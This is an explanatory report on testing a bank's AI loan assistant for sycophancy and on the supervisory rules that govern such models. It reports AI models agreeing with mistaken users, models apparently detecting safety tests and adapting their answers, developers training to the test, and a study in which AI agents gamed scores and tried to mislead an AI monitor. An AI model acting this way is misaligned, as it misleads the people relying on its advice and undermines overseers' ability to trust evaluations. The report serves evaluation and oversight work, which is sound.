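A bank might prefer to use an existing test, but the many that researchers have published measure different things. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, a benchmark whose separate tests had correlations below 0.3 with each other. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on another, let alone on add-backs.

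The mismatch is clearest with *ELEPHANT* (2025), which compares how models and humans reply to requests for personal advice. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, which records how many turns a model keeps its position and how often it changes it. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to play the user and simulate the surroundings, and another to score the conversations for problems such as sycophancy.

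| Test | What it covers | What it lacks for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Maths and medical questions, with four strengths of objection | Bank documents and stored notes, and a fair comparison of early and late objections |
| *ELEPHANT* | Personal advice and disputes | Questions with a correct answer |
| SYCON-Bench | 500 five-turn conversations on debates, stereotypes and false assumptions | Lending questions, and users who adapt to the replies |
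| FIGS | 500 ten-message conversations, some on finance and law | Use of tools, and memory across sessions |
| Petri | Open-ended probing for many kinds of bad behaviour | Fixed cases with an answer key, so it gives no flip rate |

SycEval's overall figure is also unsuitable as a pass mark. *PARROT* reports it as nearly 58%, but most of the answers that changed went from wrong to right. Gupta and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report these changes separately from changes from right to wrong, and a bank should do the same.

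These tools can still help a bank choose between vendors or suggest forms of pressure to try. Petri might show that an assistant gives in when an officer mentions a deadline, and the validator could then add deadlines to her paired test. None of them replaces a test of the bank's own assistant, with its own files and instructions.

### Questions with no agreed answer

The most serious objection is that lenders disagree about many of the questions that matter most, such as whether a borrower's expansion is wise. The validator leaves those questions out by keeping only the cases on which three lenders agree. Officers may also have more influence over the assistant on those questions, because the evidence is less decisive.

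She can test some of these questions without knowing the right answer by borrowing ELEPHANT's two-sided disputes. She would ask about the expansion once as an officer who likes it and once as an officer who doubts it, then count how often the assistant sides with both. The study of access modes scored 1,000 pairs of disputes this way without an AI grader.

Ye and colleagues' BASIL method instead compares the assistant with someone who updates rationally. Suppose the assistant, asked neutrally, puts the chance that a cost is one-off at 20%. Suppose also that, in the bank's records, officers call a cost one-off in 90% of the cases where it is and 45% of the cases where it isn't. An officer's opinion that the cost is one-off should then double the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the chance to 33%. If the assistant moves to 60%, the extra 27 points are sycophancy.

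As Ye and colleagues note, this raises the question of what the rational baseline is. A bank with good records of its officers' past judgements could estimate one for add-backs, but probably not for expansions, which are too varied. The paired test is therefore strongest on technical questions. This is a limitation, but a bank whose assistant reverses its answers on add-backs would have little reason to trust it on expansions.

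### Tests that differ from real use

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. The paired test is vulnerable to this because an assistant that answers the neutral question correctly, but keeps that answer under pressure only because it suspects a test, would have a flip rate of zero.

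A test that uses real loan files, real lending policy and the ordinary staff interface would be harder to recognise than one with an invented company. But 443 add-backs in a row from one account might still look odd, so the validator should spread them over several accounts and mix in routine requests.

Invented opinions may also differ from real ones. Zhao and colleagues used notes designed to mislead, and Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and kept the one that a particular model failed, if there was one. These choices help a test find weaknesses, but they probably exaggerate how often officers would encounter them.

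Starting from questions that officers have really asked addresses both problems, because the opinions are real and the original answers came from ordinary work, so the assistant had no test to recognise. The validator takes 400 logged questions that contain an opinion, removes the opinion, and runs them again with the stored notes switched off. If the answer changes in 48 of them, lenders have to read only those 48 to decide which answer was better. Some of the 48 changes will be due to chance, and the validator can estimate how many by also rerunning the original questions unchanged.

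This approach requires the bank to keep the conversations, and officers may write more carefully once they know validators read them. It also can't be used before launch, when there are no logs. The invented cases are better for deciding whether to approve an assistant, while the logged questions are better for finding out how much harm it does after launch.

### Training to the test

Once a test decides whether an assistant can launch, its developers have a reason to train or instruct the assistant to pass. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model trained against their grader would learn to match how the grader applies their rules and drift away from the behaviour they care about, so they want developers to use the benchmark only for evaluation. They also tuned one set of instructions against their own scoring rules. Those instructions cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four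 models they tried, but they don't treat this as proof that the instructions would work elsewhere.

A bank's project team could do the same thing innocently. If the team sees the failed cases, it may instruct the assistant never to accept an add-back for a cost that appears in earlier accounts. The flip rate on add-backs would drop, but the assistant would keep agreeing with officers about everything else.

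The validator can guard against this by keeping her cases secret from the project team and the vendor, and by replacing a quarter of them for each retest. If the assistant flips on 3% of the old cases and 11% of the new ones, somebody has probably trained it to pass the old ones. She should also include other judgements that lenders can agree on, such as whether a property valuation is out of date.

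With these precautions, a bank can meet the third condition for relying on effective challenge when the questions are technical. A test can measure sycophancy and distinguish it from chance, and BASIL's approach can often distinguish it from a reasonable response to an expert's opinion. The test mainly requires lenders' time. If each of the three spends 20 minutes on each of the 633 candidate add-backs, the work takes 633 hours, or about 16 working weeks for one person. That time would cost little compared with a loss of $1.1 million a year, but the bank can't know the size of its loss before running the test.

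## Who can challenge the assistant and get it changed

The fourth condition for relying on effective challenge is that someone independent of the people who want the assistant can get it fixed or stop lenders from using it for this work. If the validator's test shows that the loan assistant flips on 12% of add-backs, three times what the bank will tolerate, nothing improves until one of those things happens.

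### The officer as the human in the loop

When the assistant advises bank staff, the first person to check its answer is the loan officer who asked for it. He can reject any answer, but to catch a sycophantic one he has to notice his own mistake.

How much he should learn from the assistant's agreement depends on how often it agrees with him when he is wrong. Suppose he is right about 90% of add-backs. An independent reviewer agrees with 95% of his right views and 20% of his wrong ones, while a sycophantic assistant agrees with 99% and 80%. If $a$ is the rate of agreement with right views and $b$ the rate with wrong ones, then

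$$P(\text{officer is right, given agreement}) = \frac{0.9a}{0.9a + 0.1b}$$

This gives 97.7% for the independent reviewer and 91.8% for the assistant. The table shows what happens over 1,000 add-backs.

| | Independent reviewer | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and the officer is right | 855 | 891 |
| Agrees, and the officer is wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Objects, and the officer is right | 45 | 9 |
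| Objects, and the officer is wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Chance he is right after agreement | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| Chance he is wrong after an objection | 64% | 69% |

The officer had a 90% chance of being right before he asked, and the assistant's agreement should raise his confidence by less than two percentage points. If he mistakes the assistant for an independent reviewer, he will think he has a 2.3% chance of being wrong when the real figure is 8.2%.

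The assistant's objections are worth taking seriously because they are right slightly more often than the independent reviewer's. But the assistant objects to only 29 add-backs in 1,000 and misses 80 of his 100 mistakes.

### Whether professionals catch errors they share

Experiments in medicine suggest that professionals treat agreement as confirmation. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes one in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis, then saw a mock AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. In another experiment it describes, advice that agreed with people's first judgement made them more certain. Once people heeded the advice, they used it in much the same way whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from their peers. An "AI-generated" label on the assistant's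 answers may therefore not make officers more careful.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. An AI's suggestion influenced their final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. They relied on it more when they were short of time. They also relied on it more when they felt more confident in their decisions, so a confident expert is not necessarily a better check on the AI.

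*Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research showing that a biased AI can amplify people's biases, sometimes more than other people do. None of this work appears to have tested lenders, or an assistant that picks up its errors from the person meant to catch them. The results are probably too optimistic for a loan officer using such an assistant, because ordinary AI errors sometimes contradict the professional checking them.

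An officer's expertise can also make the assistant's answers worse. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that, in multi-turn conversations about medical questions, the odds of sycophancy were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople. If a model gave way to laypeople 10% of the time, it would give way to physicians nearly 23% of the time. The odds were 2.19 times as high for medical students, who know much less than physicians, but only 1.23 times as high for nurses. If a bank's assistant behaves similarly, a job title in its stored notes could make it more likely to give way to the people whose decisions matter most.

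### The approver's share of the work

The approver is better placed than the officer because the opinion under review isn't her own. Suppose she catches 80% of bad add-backs when she reads the accounts behind every memo. If the officer makes 100 of these mistakes without an assistant, the approver misses 20.

Now suppose officers drop an add-back whenever the assistant objects. The sycophantic assistant stops 20 mistakes, so 80 reach the approver. If she still reads all the accounts, only 16 get past, and the bank is slightly better off than without the assistant. But if she reads the accounts for only half the memos because of the line saying that the officer checked with the assistant, she catches 40% of the mistakes that reach her and 48 get past.

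If the approver's catch rate falls from its original 80% to below the break-even point of 75%, the bank would do better without the assistant. With the independent reviewer, she could read only half the accounts and still let just 12 mistakes through.

These figures hold only if the approver is equally good at catching every mistake. In practice, the mistakes that get past the assistant may be harder to spot, in which case she could safely reduce her own checking even less.

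### A validator who drafts with AI

Validators have no add-back to defend, but they probably have AI assistants too, since the largest US banks have given them to most of their staff. Published validation methods already use language models to write test questions and score answers. Drafting the review itself is harder, because the model has to weigh the evidence and recommend a decision.

No bank appears to have published how often its validators use AI this way, or whether the drafts lean towards what the validator already thinks. There is little reason to expect a drafting assistant to avoid this bias, especially if it runs on the same language model as the assistant under review.

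A validator can check this with another paired test. She gives the assistant the results from 50 old reviews and asks for two drafts of each, one with a note that she expects the model to pass and one with a note that she has doubts. If the recommendation changes with the note, she should write the recommendations herself.

AI is probably more useful to her for narrower checks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an example from outside banking. AI agents invented training methods to reduce faults such as sycophancy in other language models, and wrote a short paper on each method before trying it. A separate AI monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or the paper left out an important detail. Approval applied only to that exact code, so any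 edit required a new approval.

A bank could use a similar monitor to compare a project team's description of an assistant with its actual instructions and memory settings. If the description says that the assistant stores no opinions about users, the monitor can check whether it does. This question has a definite answer, and staff can ask it without telling the monitor which answer they want.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, agents tried to mislead the monitor. One agent wrote of a banned plan, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the attempts to mislead the monitor produced a top-three method, but one lucky rerun did.

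A bank's project team could benefit from the same kind of luck without intending to cheat. If a bad assistant has a 5% chance of passing the sycophancy test, five attempts give it a 23% chance of passing at least once. The validator should therefore keep the results of every attempt.

The monitor and the agents it was checking both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. This worked reasonably well in that study, although the researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. It is sensible for a validator to use a different model from the one under review, but two models can share a fault, so this alone doesn't make her review independent.

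### What the vendor lets a bank see

Only the AI company can retrain the model, unless the bank uses one with downloadable weights. The bank can send the model questions and read its answers, but usually can't inspect the training data or the reward model.

The vendor products section of the 2026 guidance doesn't formally cover the loan assistant, but a bank can borrow its principles. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that the model is fit for purpose. Either the bank or an outside party can validate the model. If the bank has customised the product, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as streamlined compared with 2011.

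A bank can do much of this without the vendor's help. It can measure the assistant's performance with a paired test and examine its own customisations (instructions, document connections and memory settings). It can't examine the development data unless the vendor agrees. Without that data, the bank can still find out whether the assistant is sycophantic, but it is harder to explain why.

Banks may soon have even less support when they ask vendors for information. In September 2026, US agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal would let a bank decide that other factors compensate when a financial technology partner is not permitted to share some of the information the bank requests. It would also drop the 2023 lists of what to consider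 in contract negotiations and ongoing monitoring. Banks would still be liable for what their vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities.

The proposal calls a relationship "higher-risk" if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of the law or material harm to the bank's finances. This fits a payment processor, whose failure could stop payments, but a sycophantic assistant can do harm without any disruption. A bank that looked only at disruption could rate the assistant's vendor as low-risk because its lenders could go back to reading the accounts themselves.

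One useful idea in the proposal is that banks could share the work through a consortium or a standard-setting organisation. Preparing the test described earlier takes about 633 hours of lenders' time, or about 63 hours per bank if ten banks share it. Ten banks would also have more bargaining power than one. They would need to keep the test cases secret from the vendor, and each bank would still have to test its own version of the assistant, because the instructions and documents differ between banks.

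Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December. A bank that wants the final text to mention the quality of a vendor's advice, as well as disruption, still has a few days to comment.

A bank could ask for the disclosures that Georgetown Law recommends, although they were written with consumer chatbots in mind. Georgetown Law wants AI companies to submit to independent audits, check whether their training data rewards agreement, and release sycophancy results before each launch. It also wants companies that find sycophancy to publish the specific changes they make to training and testing. It doubts that companies will do all this voluntarily, because it may conflict with how they make money. A bank that pays for 200,000 users is in a better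 position to insist on these disclosures than someone with a free account.

### When the model changes without notice

A vendor's update can make a validation out of date overnight, as OpenAI's unannounced change to GPT-4o could have done. The number of extra wrong answers depends on how quickly the bank notices. Suppose officers bring the assistant 300 bad add-backs a year that they favour, and an update raises its flip rate from 10% to 25%. If the bank tests only once a year and the update arrives just after a test, the assistant gives about 45 extra wrong answers before the next test. If the validator runs 100 test cases every week and detects the increase in the first test after the update, the assistant gives about one extra wrong answer.

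The bank can also ask for a contract that requires notice of updates, or pay for access to a fixed version of the model if the vendor offers one. A model with downloadable weights gives the bank the most control, because nobody outside the bank can change the copy on its computers. But the bank then has to maintain the model itself, and a fixed version keeps its faults.

### Keeping the officer's opinion out

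An assistant that can't see the officer's opinion can't be swayed by it, although it can still make ordinary mistakes. But it is hard to remove the opinion without also removing something the assistant needs. When Zhao and colleagues used a second model to filter out misleading preferences, they recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Rewording the officer's message as a question is a simpler approach. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten assertions that varied in how certain the speaker was and who held the belief. Two language models graded the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

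Sycophancy was almost absent in response to questions and 24 percentage points higher in response to assertions. Assertions beginning with "I am convinced that" produced more sycophancy than those beginning with "I believe that", which produced more than plain statements.

The researchers then tried several remedies on the assertions. The table converts each effect from their statistical model's logarithmic scale into the reduction in the odds that an answer scores above any given level of sycophancy.

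| Remedy | Reduction in the odds |
|---|---|
| One model rewords the assertion as a question, and another sees only the question | 81% |
| The same model rewords the assertion, then answers | 62% |
| An instruction to answer without being sycophantic | 46% |
| The model changes "I believe" to "the user believes", then answers | 21% |

The last remedy, an instruction not to be sycophantic, was tested in a separate comparison that used only first-person assertions. It reduced the odds by 50%, so it worked much better than moving the opinion into the third person.

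Rewording worked best when the answering model never received the original message. This is a strong argument for rewording the officer's message in separate software before it reaches the assistant.

It is less clear how well this would work on add-backs. Dubois and colleagues chose questions with no single correct answer, so they couldn't measure whether rewording made the answers more accurate. They tested only single messages and warn that automatic rewording could subtly change what the user meant or lead to evasive answers.

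In a bank, the main danger of rewording a question is losing evidence. Suppose the officer writes, "We have the contract showing that the plant was sold in December, so I think the add-back is fair." A careless rewording would be "Is the add-back fair?", which removes the best reason to accept it. A good rewording would keep the sale and the contract and drop only his conclusion. The validator can test for this by including cases where the officer's opinion is right and well supported, and counting how often rewording turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

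Rewording also does nothing about stored notes or a draft memo in the bank's files. The bank can switch off memory for questions about credit decisions, though this makes the assistant less convenient to use. It can also have the approver ask the assistant a neutral question before she reads the officer's recommendation, then compare the answer with the memo. This needs no new software.

### A second model told to disagree

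A bank could instead have a second model argue against the officer. Its objections would be informative, as effective challenge requires, only if the model objected more often when he was wrong.

Suppose the officer is wrong about 10% of add-backs, and the second model objects to 90% of his wrong views and 60% of his right ones. Over 1,000 add-backs, it raises 90 sound objections and 540 needless ones. When it objects, the chance that he is wrong is only 14%, hardly more than the 10% overall. Officers would soon learn to skip the objections, including the sound ones.

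A second model given the neutral question without the officer's opinion should do better. The bank would show its answer only when it conflicts with the officer's view. If the second model were as good as the independent reviewer in the earlier example, it would flag 125 add-backs in 1,000 and be right about 80 of them. This is close to running a paired test on every question and requires roughly one extra answer each time.

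There seems to be little published evidence on how well either design works in banking. Sawant's investment assistant originally gave free-form scores for how well an investor's reasoning was holding up, but these drifted unpredictably. He replaced them with four fixed ratings, from "confirmed" to "broken", and required specific evidence for each change. A bank could similarly require the second model to cite a line in the accounts or the lending policy for every objection. An officer can check a specific objection like "the same cost appears in all three years" in a minute, but can't check a vague one like "this adjustment may be aggressive".

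### Retraining the model

Retraining could reduce the sycophancy itself, so the bank wouldn't have to hide opinions from the assistant. In 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* showed that language models with up to 540 billion parameters would agree with an obviously wrong sum if the user did, even when they would otherwise have rejected it. Further training on artificial examples reduced this. It worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims the model couldn't already judge correctly. This could be a problem for add-backs, which the model may not judge correctly even without pressure.

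The AI agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues mostly built on this approach. Their target for sycophancy was Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip. Almost all their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method closed:

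$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

In two runs with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy. If a vendor could cut the loan assistant's flip rate by a similar proportion, the rate would fall from 12% to about 9%, still more than twice the 4% threshold. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks didn't measure add-backs and Qwen3.5-2B is far smaller than the models banks usually buy.

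The agents also reduced nine other faults, including deception and hallucination. For all ten faults, the best method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. But training against just one benchmark didn't produce a general improvement. A vendor that retrained its model only on the bank's failed add-backs might therefore fix those cases but few others.

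Retraining may also make the models worse at following instructions. Their scores on this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and a consistent fall across ten cases is hard to dismiss as chance. This matters to a bank because an assistant that follows instructions less reliably may also be worse at applying the lending policy.

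The method may be practical for vendors. In a separate experiment, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment across the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks and audits as only proxies for how a model misbehaves in real use, and they didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Lending may also be further from the training examples than any of their test settings. When a vendor announces that it has reduced sycophancy, a bank should therefore repeat the paired test rather than rely on the announcement.

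### Limits on what staff may ask

If no remedy gets the assistant below the threshold, the bank can stop lenders from using it for the questions it handles badly. The Federal Reserve mentions limits on use as one possible control when a bank needs to use a model before validation is complete.

*Why LLMs Give In* provides some evidence that narrow limits could work. In its single-message tests, sycophancy varied 67-fold across medical questions but only 3.2-fold across models. Models gave way on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in the other categories.

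Suppose a bank finds a similar pattern, with a flip rate of 16% on cash-flow adjustments and 4% on everything else. If adjustments make up a fifth of the questions, blocking them would remove half of the flips and leave 80% of the assistant's work untouched. The bank would need to run its paired test on several kinds of question to know which to block.

A written policy against asking about adjustments would probably be weak, because the officer can ask whether the costs "look unusual" and get much the same advice. The bank could use software that recognises such questions and returns the relevant pages of the accounts without an opinion. Some officers may then take the question to a different AI tool, which the bank hasn't tested. A bank that blocks the question also loses the assistant's correct objections, which in the earlier example caught 20 mistakes in 1,000 add-backs.

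### What a bank can do alone

A bank can make its validators independent without outside help, because it decides whom they report to, how it pays them, and whether the project team chooses the tests. It can also supply most of the expertise by pairing an experienced lender with someone who understands language models. A small bank may have to hire the language model expert from outside or share one with other banks.

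Influence is a harder requirement to meet, because the 2026 guidance calls for challengers to have the standing to "effect any change", and no bank's validator literally has that over a model another company trains. She can ask for retraining but can't order it. The bank can still give her authority over everything it controls, including the model's instructions and memory, the rewording of questions, the choice of vendor and the permitted uses.

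That is enough to meet the fourth condition, which requires only that challengers can force the bank to change or restrict the assistant. The loan officer can't meet it because he shares the mistake, and the vendor isn't independent of its own product. An independent validator can meet it if the bank lets her findings override the head of lending's wishes.

A validator must also be able to use her authority in practice. Morrison Foerster explains that the OCC's framework describes people as "on the loop" when they monitor a system and have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If thousands of lenders depend on the assistant and nobody has planned how they would work without it, managers may refuse to let a validator withdraw it, even though she has the authority to do so. The bank can test whether lenders can work without the assistant by switching off its credit advice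 for a week and seeing whether lending continues.

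## What supervisors can enforce

If a bank won't test its loan assistant, or ignores a bad result, its supervisor has to insist that it run the test or act on the result. The supervisor's ability to do so is the fifth condition for relying on effective challenge. Three banks that lost billions of dollars show how supervision has worked in practice. Each had people whose job was to question risky decisions.

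### The London Whale

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was building very large positions in credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders nicknamed one of its London staff the Whale because his trades moved the market. The positions had begun to breach the bank's cap on the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day.

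The bank then switched to a new VaR model. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), the new model showed much less risk, but the bank kept the limits it had set under the old one. The office could therefore keep adding risk without breaching those limits. It eventually lost more than $6 billion.

GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's own task force blamed operational errors in the new model for hiding the losses. The task force found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. To measure how far a rate had moved, one spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. This error halves every measured movement, which makes a portfolio look far safer than it is. For example, if a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give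 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%.

A separate review group at the bank approved the model in January 2012, less than a year after the agencies issued the 2011 guidance. The task force found that the group did only limited testing and that the investment office had pressed for a quick decision. It thought this pressure might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

The bank had a much better warning. ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* reports that in February 2012 another risk measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion on the trades, and that a key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". The projection turned out to be about right, but the bank accepted the calculation that showed less risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale”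 Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), found that staff routinely reported breaches of risk limits. The bank mostly ignored these reports or raised the limit.

Supervisors acted only after the loss. Senate investigators faulted the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly, but also accused the bank of trying to hide its losses from regulators (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The OCC issued its order in January 2013, and the Federal Reserve (2013) announced its own the same day. American Banker's *Are regulatory orders against JPMorgan just a slap on the wrist* quotes the Federal Reserve's criticism of how the bank oversaw model validation for the investment office. That September, American and British regulators imposed penalties of about $920 million. The OCC based its share on unsafe and unsound practices, still the most important legal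 ground for acting on a badly managed model.

The OCC's order required JPMorgan to comply with the 2011 guidance. The bank had to give its model reviewers explicit authority to make "credible challenges to model developers" and stop them from relying too much on what developers told them. It also had to prevent staff from using an approved model in ways materially inconsistent with its approval, unless a senior manager agreed in writing. Under a similar rule for AI assistants, lenders could not ask an assistant about add-backs if the bank had approved it only for finding documents. However, the order applied only to JPMorgan, and the OCC issued it after the bank had lost the money.

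### Silicon Valley Bank

Ten years later, Silicon Valley Bank also changed a calculation after the result exceeded a limit. Its customers, mostly technology companies and their investors, had deposited far more than it could lend, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank had set a limit on how much a rise in rates could reduce the value of its equity, and its model showed that it had exceeded that limit.

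The result depended on how long the bank assumed depositors would leave their money in place at low rates. Suppose a hypothetical bank has $100 of bonds, $90 of deposits and $10 of equity. If rates rise by two percentage points, bonds with an average life of five years lose about 10%, or $10. Low-rate deposits offset part of this loss, and they offset more of it the longer they stay.

| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Loss of equity |
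|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $10 | $3.60 | 64% |
| Four years | $10 | $7.20 | 28% |

If this bank's limit is 50%, the longer assumption turns a breach into a pass, although the bank hasn't sold a single bond.

Silicon Valley Bank lengthened its assumption about how long deposits would stay in April 2022. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published in April 2023, found the change poorly supported, partly because depositors tend to leave sooner when rates rise. In March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day and the bank failed.

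In several annual reviews before the bank failed, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the issue until late 2022. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was or done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion.

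### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had adequate warnings but didn't act on them. Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, used money from several banks to make huge bets on a few companies' shares. When those shares fell in March 2021, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

The law firm Paul, Weiss, investigating for Credit Suisse's board, found that Archegos had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits. Risk staff had noticed, but they let the business side give Archegos more time and didn't insist on more collateral. In July 2023, the Federal Reserve imposed a $268.5 million penalty and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority imposed an £87 million one. UBS had to pay both because it had just bought Credit Suisse.

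| Bank | Model or people? | When supervisors acted |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Both: a spreadsheet error, and people who accepted a welcome result | After the loss |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Both: a poorly supported assumption that suited managers | Before the failure, but too slowly |
| Credit Suisse | Mainly people, who gave way to the business | After the loss |

The loan officer's add-back resembles the first two cases because a borrower who failed a test passes after somebody changes an assumption. An assistant that approves the change because the officer favours it does what JPMorgan's reviewers may have done under pressure, but one sentence is enough to persuade it.

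These cases probably make supervisors look less effective than they are, because criticism that prevents a loss usually stays confidential. But all three banks had people in the right jobs to challenge the decision, so an examiner will learn very little by checking only that such people exist.

### Guidance without force

Examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, according to Davis Polk. But the OCC states that the 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it.

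This applies to every model, including the loan-default models that the guidance covers. The agencies' exclusion of generative AI therefore makes less legal difference than it seems to, because ending it would not require any bank to test its assistant for sycophancy.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left themselves one route, in a footnote warning that they may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank just for skipping the paired test. She has to show that the bank broke a law or did something unsafe or unsound, and two of the three agencies have since made that harder.

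### A higher bar for criticism

For decades, no regulation defined an unsafe or unsound practice. John Horne, a federal regulator, described it to Congress in 1966 as imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss, and some courts relied on his description. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* replaced this with a test that requires material financial harm to be likely, not just possible.

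The rule also covers matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are formal but confidential criticisms that a bank must remedy. It took effect on 2 November (law firm Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). Examiners now have three main ways to respond to a weakness.

| Response | What the examiner must show | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness in the bank's policies, practices, condition or operations | Nothing |
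| MRA | Imprudence that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm in foreseeable conditions, or a violation of banking law | Correct the problem |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudence that is likely to cause material financial harm | Comply with an order, and sometimes pay a penalty |

For the last two, harm that has already happened and a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits also count. Financial harm means damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. The OCC and FDIC declined to set numerical thresholds for "likely" or "material", or to say how soon the harm must occur. They said they will set a lower threshold for banks whose size, complexity and activities make them riskier, and may consider harm to a single line of business at those banks.

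An observation gives an examiner very little leverage. She can't require a plan in response or track whether the bank does anything. She also can't turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it at several examinations. She can use the underlying facts when she helps set the bank's confidential ratings, and she can issue an MRA later if the situation gets bad enough. Even ignoring an MRA isn't automatically an unsafe or unsound practice.

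The OCC is applying the same approach to old criticisms. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that in February the OCC began reviewing outstanding MRAs that hadn't led to enforcement, to see whether they concerned material financial risks. In August, the OCC (2026) rewrote its enforcement manuals and proposed to separate "substantive" violations of law from "technical" ones, which it would handle without an MRA.

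The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Its examiners are therefore unlikely to be much tougher on a bank's AI assistant than those at the OCC or FDIC.

### The case for the new limits

The agencies want examiners and banks to spend their time on risks that could cause serious losses. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, contrasts these risks with concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The agencies also think a clear standard will make findings easier for banks to appeal, and that directors should be free to make ordinary business decisions themselves.

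MRAs can be expensive. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, partly because they will hire fewer consultants, who can charge up to $1,200 an hour.

This argument has some force for AI. A bank could respond to criticism of its AI policy by lengthening the policy, while its assistant went on agreeing with mistaken officers. An examiner who has to show financial harm must ask the right question, which is how the assistant affects the bank's loans. Leaving harmless uses alone is also reasonable. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

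### The case against them

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposed rule. Some opponents argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies replied that this didn't match their experience. Other opponents warned that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it, and that the rule would miss risks that are improbable but very damaging.

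The agencies respond that the threshold for an MRA is lower than for an unsafe or unsound practice, so examiners can still step in early. They think an MRA under the new standard could have addressed the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022.

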